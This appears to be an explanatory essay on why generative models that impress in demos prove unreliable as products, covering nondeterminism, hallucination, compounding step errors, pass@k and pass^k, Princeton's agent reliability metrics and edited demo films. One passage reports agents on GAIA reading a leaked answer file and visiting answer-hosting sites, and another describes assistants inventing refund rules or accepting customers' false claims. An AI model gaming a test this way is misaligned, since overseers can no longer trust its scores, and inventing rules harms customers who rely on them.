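# Designing Products Around Unreliable Generative Models: From Impressive Demos to Dependable Tools

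## What a demo shows and what a dependable tool must do

A generative model is a program that produces text, code, images or actions by sampling from probabilities it has learned from large amounts of data. Companies now build these models into customer-service assistants, coding tools, search engines and office software. Many of these products are impressive in demos but fail too often for anyone to depend on them. Product teams work around this by choosing tasks where a mistake does little harm, restricting what the model may do, checking its output, and passing doubtful cases to people.

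A demo on one input shows that the system works on that input, but a company selling the system needs it to work on nearly every input its customers will send. The company cannot see those inputs in advance.

In a June 2025 talk, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, summarized the difference between a demo and a product in a line of mock code: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In Python, any() is true if at least one item in a list is true, while all() is true only if every item is (Josiah Wang, *NumPy functions*). The quotation comes from Shawn Wang's *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), which pieced the talk together from tweets and slides. The line isn't in the published transcript, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, so it probably comes from a slide. In the talk, Karpathy describes a half-hour ride he took around Palo Alto in 2013 with a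 friend who worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company. (He dated the ride to "2014 or something like that" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.) The car needed no human intervention, and he thought self-driving was imminent. Driverless taxis have since arrived, but Karpathy still described the problem as unsolved in 2025.

In the interview he also said he thinks the gap between demo and product is widest where failures are serious, as in driving or in software that holds people's personal data, and that many jobs are not like that. Taken literally, works.all() is also too strict a standard, since no product works on every input. A fairer standard is that a product must work on nearly all the inputs it will meet, and that failures must be rarer where they are more serious.

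A generative model can also succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same input, so a demo shows only that one input worked on one run. Researchers measure reliability across runs with pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed), which apply Karpathy's any and all to repeated runs instead of different inputs.

### Pilots, production and reliability

A demo shows a system under conditions the presenters choose. A pilot is a limited trial with real users before general release. Production means routine use by real users on inputs the builders did not choose.

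Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are generative models that run in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a company database, to take several steps towards a goal. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. One agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifying risks. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noticed that Karpathy uses "agent" to mean something closer to an employee or intern a company might hire, which explains some of the disagreement about whether agents have arrived yet.

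Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Pan and colleagues define reliability, following a 1990 standard from the engineering body IEEE, as "the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified ...". Applying this definition requires specifying the period, the environment and what counts as a failure. A demo has to work for a few minutes on the presenter's laptop, while a product may have to work for a year in the hands of the general public. The same system can therefore be very reliable as a demo and unreliable as a product.

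Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result. It is narrower than reliability, because a system can be consistently wrong.

A highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine an extreme case, a program that would never state a falsehood but that almost nobody would pay for. It has a fixed list of questions and answers plus a calculator, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else.

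### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model, the kind of generative model that writes text, works one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far and computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. The usual formula is

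$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. The draw matters more than it may seem to, because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. Two runs that part at a single word can end up at different conclusions.

Builders often cannot set the temperature to zero to make the software always take the most probable token, though this seems like the obvious fix for inconsistent output. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't let customers change the temperature, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they tried to hold it at zero across 15 models.

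Where the setting does exist, answers still vary. Horace He, of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. He repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same graphics chip and got identical results every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because these chips run many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order.

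The main cause turned out to be the varying number of requests the server handles at once. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so the rounding in one person's answer depends on how busy the server is. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but occasionally two candidate tokens are almost tied and the rounding determines which one is chosen.

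He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 responses to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". Both are true, so this difference does no harm. Variation may do more harm in reasoning models. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect whether the final answer is right.

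Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. When He rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. A separate speed test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. The research organisation LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for serving models, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Its version also lets users fix the random seed, so that output repeats even at higher temperatures. Repeatability makes errors easier to investigate, but it doesn't make an answer correct, and it applies only to requests that match exactly.

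Real users almost never word the same request identically. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". The researchers had a model write five paraphrases of every task in two test collections, then compared success on the paraphrases with success on the originals. Some models did about as well on the paraphrases, while others did considerably worse. Surprisingly, most of the same models coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. Harmless rewording often caused more trouble than these tool failures, though the researchers caution that they tested only some of the disturbances an agent meets in practice.

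Models are also uneven across tasks. Karpathy describes them as superhuman at some problems while making mistakes on others that no person would make, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". Those examples are now dated. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, counted letters reliably. The unevenness still matters for anyone watching a demo. When a person solves a hard problem, the audience can reasonably assume that they can solve easy ones too, but that inference is much weaker for a model.

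### Why false answers sound certain

Variation is a bigger problem because wrong answers often look just like right ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

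The paper traces them to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to match the patterns in a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier job, which is to look at a plausible statement and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can do that job after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They then prove that

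$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it misjudges in the yes-or-no task. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text, and it tends to be small after pretraining. When |V|/|E| and δ are both small, a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones must also generate false ones, about twice as often as it misjudges statements.

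Birthdays fit the conditions. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern predicts the right one, so a model depends on the date appearing in its training text, preferably often. Models can reliably give Einstein's birthday because it appears often. For arbitrary facts like these, according to the theory, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, as a birthday in an obituary might. This is true even if the training data contains no mistakes.

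Developers then refine the model in post-training, often to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain to the tests that developers optimise for. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Training on human ratings may also contribute, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), because raters prefer responses that agree with them.

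Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends partly on whether declining to respond counts as an answer. The same paper cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply to such arguments that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, those fresh from pretraining, because a system can always decline to answer. Both claims can be true. A product team still has to decide how often the system should decline, and a demo gives almost no information about that, since presenters rarely ask questions they expect it to refuse.

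### How this differs from an ordinary bug

Most conventional software is deterministic, meaning a given input always produces the same output. If an invoice program miscalculates tax on orders above a certain size, it will do so every time. A developer can reproduce the error, find the faulty line, correct it and add a test to catch the error if it returns. Programmers dread the exceptions, such as bugs that depend on the timing of parallel processes, because they are hard to reproduce.

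A language model's false statements come from the same billions of weights as its correct ones, so there is no faulty line of code to fix. A developer who runs the request again may get a good response. If the error recurs, developers usually start by changing the prompt, the written instructions sent with every request, so the change can also disturb answers that were fine before. New model versions can cause similar trouble. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fitted their prompts and tests so closely to one model that a newer one could break the product, and they kept the old model running alongside it.

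### A refund assistant, first as a demo and then as a service

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant that answers refund questions. For the demo, a presenter puts the shop's refund policy into the prompt, types that headphones bought two weeks ago have stopped working on the left side, and asks whether a refund is possible. Within seconds the assistant correctly replies that the purchase falls inside the thirty-day period, that faulty goods qualify, and that a return label will follow by email. Even if the presenter rigged nothing, the audience has seen the assistant answer only one question, on one run, phrased by someone who had read the policy.

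Now the shop puts the assistant on its website. One customer asks to "end my plan and get last month back", but the policy is worded in terms of cancelling a subscription. Another received a discounted item as a gift from abroad, and the policy does not mention gifts. The assistant should say that a member of staff will have to check, but a model whose training rewarded guessing may invent a specific rule, including a number of days. A customer who insists that an employee already promised the money may get a reply that accepts the claim. A customer who dislikes an answer can ask again and may get a better one.

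How much this matters depends on what happens to the reply. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools whose output a person reviews from services whose output is the final action. If a clerk reads each draft before it goes out, the clerk will catch most of the invented rules. If the assistant writes to customers directly, the shop has to honour the rule or argue about it. If the assistant can also issue refunds, an invented rule can lead it to pay out money by mistake. In Rabanser and colleagues' simulated customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

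To call its assistant reliable in the IEEE sense, the shop would have to count failures over a set period, such as a month of ordinary traffic. It would first have to decide which failures matter, such as promises that its policy does not contain.

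## How small error rates add up, and how reliability is measured

The shop's refund assistant has several things to do before it can pay anyone. It has to identify the customer, find the order, read the policy, compare the dates, work out the amount and send the payment. Suppose it gets each of these six steps right 95% of the time, and that success on one step has no bearing on the next. It gets the first two right with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Each further step multiplies that figure by 0.95 again, so the assistant completes about 74% of refunds without an error. In general, for n independent steps that each succeed with probability p,

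$$P(\text{no errors in } n \text{ steps}) = p^n$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error about 36% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error about 37% of the time. The rates are close because both agents make one error per task on average (20 × 0.05 and 100 × 0.01). When errors are also rare, the chance of making none is roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average number of errors per task, and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37.

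| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For a 100-step agent to finish nine tasks in ten, each step needs to succeed about 99.9% of the time. That rate is hard to verify, because an error that happens once in a thousand steps probably won't show up in a few hundred trial steps.

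### Where the formula goes wrong

Agents can do better than p^n because their errors cluster. Suppose one task in twenty involves a corrupted customer record, and an agent gets every step of those tasks wrong and every other step right. It gets 95% of its steps right and finishes 95% of its 20-step tasks, rather than the 36% given by p^n. The exact calculation multiplies together the chance of getting each step right given that all the earlier steps went right. These conditional chances are often higher than p, because a run that has gone well so far is probably an easy one.

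Agents can also notice and repair their errors. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a fictional online shop for computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs", so a search for the customer's spelling found nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not rely on the empty result and searched by product name as well. If an agent errs with probability e on each step and repairs a share r of its errors, each step succeeds with probability 1 − e(1 − r). Repairing four errors in five raises a 95% success rate per step to 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 82%.

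Steps also differ in difficulty, which a single value of p hides. GPT-5.2, the best model in that test, failed about 40% of the tasks in December 2025. A 95% success rate per step would produce the same failure rate on ten-step tasks, but the failed runs suggest a different cause. Weaker models tended to make mistakes early, such as putting a value in the wrong search field. Stronger models usually completed the searches and then missed an inference. In a task to find support tickets that belonged under "returns", GPT-5 retrieved a message from a parent who wanted a refund for something their child had bought and mentioned that the package had arrived. It did not infer that the parent would be returning the goods. More accurate searching would not have helped, because the failure came from a single hard step.

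So a per-step success rate gives only a rough forecast of how often an agent finishes its tasks. To measure that, a team has to run whole tasks, each several times.

### Counting success over repeated runs

The same arithmetic applies when an agent attempts one task k times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

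Researchers then average over all the tasks in a test. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. A mathematician who wants one valid proof and has a program to check candidates cares about pass@k. The shop cares about pass^k, because a customer who receives a wrong refund gains nothing from the next customer's correct one.

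Nobody knows p exactly, so both figures have to be estimated from a limited number of runs. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and worked out how often four runs picked from those six would all be right. If five of the six were right, there are 15 ways to pick four runs, and 5 of them leave out the wrong run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/3. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 0.48, and on average that shortcut overestimates pass^4.

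Two agents with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. A steady agent might always solve the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, while an erratic agent might have an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The steady agent's pass^5 is 0.80 because it succeeds all five times on four-fifths of its tasks and never on the others. The erratic agent's is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If one success in five attempts is enough, the erratic agent looks almost perfect. The shop would probably still prefer the steady one, because staff would learn within a few weeks which requests it can't handle and could take those over. Any request might go wrong with the erratic agent, so staff would have to check them all.

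The last row of the table is a score that Rabanser and colleagues use to tell such agents apart. For each task they take $\hat p$, the share of runs that succeeded, and compute

$$C_{\text{out}} = (2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

The result is 1 if every run had the same outcome, whether success or failure, and 0 if half the runs succeeded. If 80% succeeded, it is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

The group's early preprint used a different formula, which gave a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results. It estimated the spread of outcomes with a method meant for inferring the spread of a wider population from a sample. For pass-or-fail results, this overstates the spread by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, and the software set the resulting negative scores to zero. Four readers reported the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public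 dashboard. The preprint's consistency scores therefore can't be compared with the current ones.

The corrected score reflects only the runs that took place, so a small number of runs makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its score from five runs would average 0.2, because sometimes all or most of the runs agree by luck.

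### Four dimensions of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They looked at how engineers assess reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet fit agents, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route and users may ask it for almost anything. They do not claim to replace that definition, and their scores cover behaviour that researchers can measure now. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

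Consistency covers how an agent works as well as what it achieves. To compare the routes an agent takes, the researchers record its sequence of actions on each run. They measure how far the mix of actions differs between two runs (with a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence) and how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one sequence into the other. An auditor who has to sign off on an agent's procedure would care about both. Resource consistency is

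$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

where R is a list of resources such as money, time and tool calls, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of each one across runs. If an agent's costs typically vary by half their average, the score is $e^{-0.5}$, about 0.61. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, routes and resources.

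Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy under normal conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

The researchers compute this score separately for tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions, then average the three. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their instructions scores 0.75 for reworded instructions. Because the score is a ratio, an agent that rarely succeeds even without these changes can score very well.

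Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence is any guide to its results, which matters to a company that wants to send only doubtful cases to staff. Calibration compares confidence with success rates, so that a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an agent is right on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers to check. The overall predictability score therefore uses the Brier score, which depends on both:

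$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\text{mean}\left[(c-y)^2\right]$$

Here c is the stated confidence on a task, y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the mean is taken over all tasks. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same accuracy that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong scores 0.97.

Safety, in the narrow sense Rabanser and colleagues use, concerns how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how bad the consequences are. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The two combine as

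$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out of it because an average could hide a rare disaster, such as an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. They treat safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet.

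### How the Princeton group tested fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

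They planned to run each task five times. They then repeated the tasks with the reworded instructions, which GPT-4o had written to resemble hurried typing, and with altered data formats, such as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. In another set of runs, the testing software made tools fail at random. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a model judge (a generative model that grades another's output) checked for rule violations.

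Some of these tests were easier than they sound. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the researchers' pseudocode, the software then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see a fault on about 2% of its calls. The rewordings were uneven too. One GAIA question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording of it opens with "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and goes on to name Paris, so the agent only has to find the population.

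### What the tests showed

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools leaves fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does, though they say the difference may have other causes. *New Paper*, a post in two of the researchers' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had already reported modest gains when it announced the preprint, which covered 14 models.

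The table below compares the oldest model with two recent ones on the 26 airline tasks, using figures from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
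| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |

Calibration and compliance improved most. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in almost two-thirds of its runs, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5. Outcome consistency barely changed, even though accuracy almost quadrupled. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for rewording shows the weakness of the ratio, since a model that fails four out of five tasks has little accuracy to lose.

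The samples are small. The reported percentages fit three runs of each task better than the planned five, because 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 runs and no number of successes out of 130 rounds to it. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, and the gap in compliance between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is a single run.

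On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of questions correctly, but its overall consistency was only 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that reliability scores follow accuracy only loosely. An agent that got 25.7% of the questions right and one that got 76.2% right both have an overall reliability of 0.82. The least accurate agent got 12.9% right, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 is among the best because it fails the same questions nearly every time. A high reliability score therefore does not mean that a system usually works, and anyone choosing a product would need to consider accuracy as well.

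From run to run, the agents varied the order of their actions more than the mix. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions but 0.53 for consistency in their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

Rewording had a greater effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. Agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy after a rewording, and the agent with the best overall reliability kept only 77%. Fourteen of the 15 agents kept at least 95% under injected faults, but this is less impressive because few faults reached them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little damage in τ-bench, where few actions are possible. They say it can send an agent on a different search on the open web, and later steps then build on the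 mistake.

Stated confidence became a better guide to average performance than to whether an individual answer was correct. On GAIA, the most accurate agent scored 79.2% but had a discrimination score of 0.57, meaning its stated confidence was higher for successes than for failures only slightly more often than chance.

### Limits of the evidence, and an objection

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents meet in practice, and that they ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and passes its requests to tools. A different scaffold might change the results. Their model judge can make mistakes, and the choice and weighting of the twelve measures are partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give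 the best accuracy.

Flaws in a benchmark can also distort the scores. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident. Predictability improved for almost every agent once the researchers dropped the faulty airline tasks. On GAIA, some agents had found the answers. A file in the agent's working directory contained them, the file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The Princeton group reports that it closed all three routes before the final version.

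In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability removes the need to measure reliability separately only if a model is perfectly accurate. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. They say that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can still differ as the steady and erratic agents do.

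Accuracy below 100% still limits how inconsistent an agent can be. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If average accuracy is a, pass^k is lowest, at a^k, when every task succeeds equally often, and highest, at a, when each task either always succeeds or always fails. At 80% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, while at 99% it can only be between 0.95 and 0.99. Over 100 runs, the range at 99% accuracy widens to between 0.37 and 0.99, and an assistant that handles the same kind of request all day is closer to that case. High accuracy on one set of wordings also does not guarantee high accuracy on others.

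### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested newer models that are close to perfect on a single try. They collected questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details like names or layout but need the same reasoning. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 questions six times without tools. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

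The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 18.6% on that measure, even though it almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right. Small differences on a single try became large ones on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the former and 29.4 on the latter.

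The results also show how well p^n fits real models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 16 answers were independent, its single-try score of 97.8% would give a family pass^4 of about 70%. It actually scored 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it answered correctly on only some runs.

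The formula works well across the different questions in a family. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four runs right on 93.8% of questions on average. If failures were independent, it would do so for every question in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴). The measured figure was 80.5%, so a model that fails one question is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had just one failed question, and the model answered the other three correctly on every run. A developer who tests one version of a request therefore learns less than one might expect about similar versions.

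Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families, against 64% to 89% on families with images. Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. A refund assistant that reads only typed messages would make fewer visual mistakes, but it would still be prone to these other errors.

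These scores probably understate how well models do on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had failed. The selection did not directly target 16 of the 18 models, which came out after the questions had been collected. Volunteers working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. The volunteers never saw the variants or repeated a question, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

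## How demos hide failure and why audiences believe them

Kelly and colleagues counted all six runs of every question, but a company giving a demo doesn't have to count its failures. It chooses the inputs and the operator, and in a film it also chooses which attempts to keep. These choices make success more likely in the demo than in ordinary use, even when nobody means to deceive.

### Getting a good take from a poor system

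Suppose the shop's refund assistant handles a certain request correctly only 20% of the time. A single live attempt would probably embarrass the presenter. If the presenter films ten independent attempts instead, the chance of getting at least one good take is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10} = 1-0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

which is simply pass@10 for that request. The audience sees one correct answer and none of the failures.

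Cutting between scenes helps even more when the task is long. If each of the six steps in a refund worked 20% of the time, an unbroken run would succeed about once in 15,600 attempts. But a presenter who films each step separately, ten times, has about a 51% chance of a good take of every step (0.893⁶), and with twenty takes per step the chance is 93%. A continuous take is therefore much stronger evidence than a film with cuts, though the presenter may still have discarded earlier takes.

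The more takes a demo clip was chosen from, the less evidence it gives about how often the system works, and viewers rarely know how many there were. Suppose a system succeeds either 20% or 90% of the time, and a viewer initially considers the two rates equally likely. One live success is 4.5 times as likely at the higher rate, so the viewer should then be about 82% confident that the higher rate is correct. If the clip is the best of ten takes, the viewer should be only about 53% confident, because even a system that works 20% of the time would probably succeed at least once in ten tries.

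A presenter can hide failure without any retakes by choosing the inputs. The steady agent in the previous section always solves the same 80% of its tasks, so someone who has rehearsed with it can draw every example from that 80% and never fail, even live in front of a sceptical audience. An agent that always solves the same 5% would look just as good. A skilled operator gains a similar advantage during the demo by knowing which wording works and which follow-up questions to avoid.

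New users don't have this knowledge. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday. All were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. The participants were impressed and generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple and doable. They still struggled, partly because the agents' abilities did not match their expectations. The researchers blame demo videos, funding pitches, media hype and benchmarks for overstating how well agents work, but they did not test that claim.

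A demo also usually ends before an error could do damage. When the refund assistant invents a rule on stage, no customer relies on it and the shop loses no money. Often nobody checks the answer against the policy.

Viewers also select demos when they choose which clips to share. If a hundred teams each film one attempt with a system that works 20% of the time, about twenty will get a good clip. People share those clips, so the public sees about twenty successes and no failures, even though no team cherry-picked its result.

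### What an honest trial proves

Now suppose the shop avoids all this. It draws ten requests at random from its real traffic, runs the assistant once on each and counts every result. All ten are correct. A fairly unreliable assistant could still get this result by luck, so it doesn't show that the assistant almost never fails.

To find the lowest success rate that the trial leaves plausible, statisticians commonly look for the p at which n successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

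$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten successes in a row show only that the success rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. An assistant that fails on a quarter of requests would pass a ten-request trial about one time in twenty.

| Successes in a row, no failures | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 5% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 30 | at least 90% |
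| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |
| 2,995 | at least 99.9% |

As an approximation, n successes without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. If the trial includes one failure, the shop needs 473 requests rather than 299 to support a 99% success rate. That figure is a lower limit, and the true rate is probably higher, but a company deciding whether to let the assistant pay out money needs to know how low the rate could plausibly be.

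The calculation also assumes that the requests resemble the ones customers will send, and that nobody picked them for being easy. If the presenter chose the requests, ten successes don't establish any particular success rate in production.

### Google's Gemini film

In December 2023 Google released a film introducing Gemini, its new family of models, that seemed to show Gemini watching a person's hands and chatting with them in real time. It interpreted a drawing as the artist added each line and explained a vanishing-coin trick. Google confirmed in the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* that it had made the film by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Parmy Olson, the Bloomberg columnist who broke the story, pointed out that the voice in the film was reading out prompts that people had written, according to Deseret News (2023).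 *Google's Multimodal Challenger* noted that the model had replied in text and that the film left out some of the prompts.

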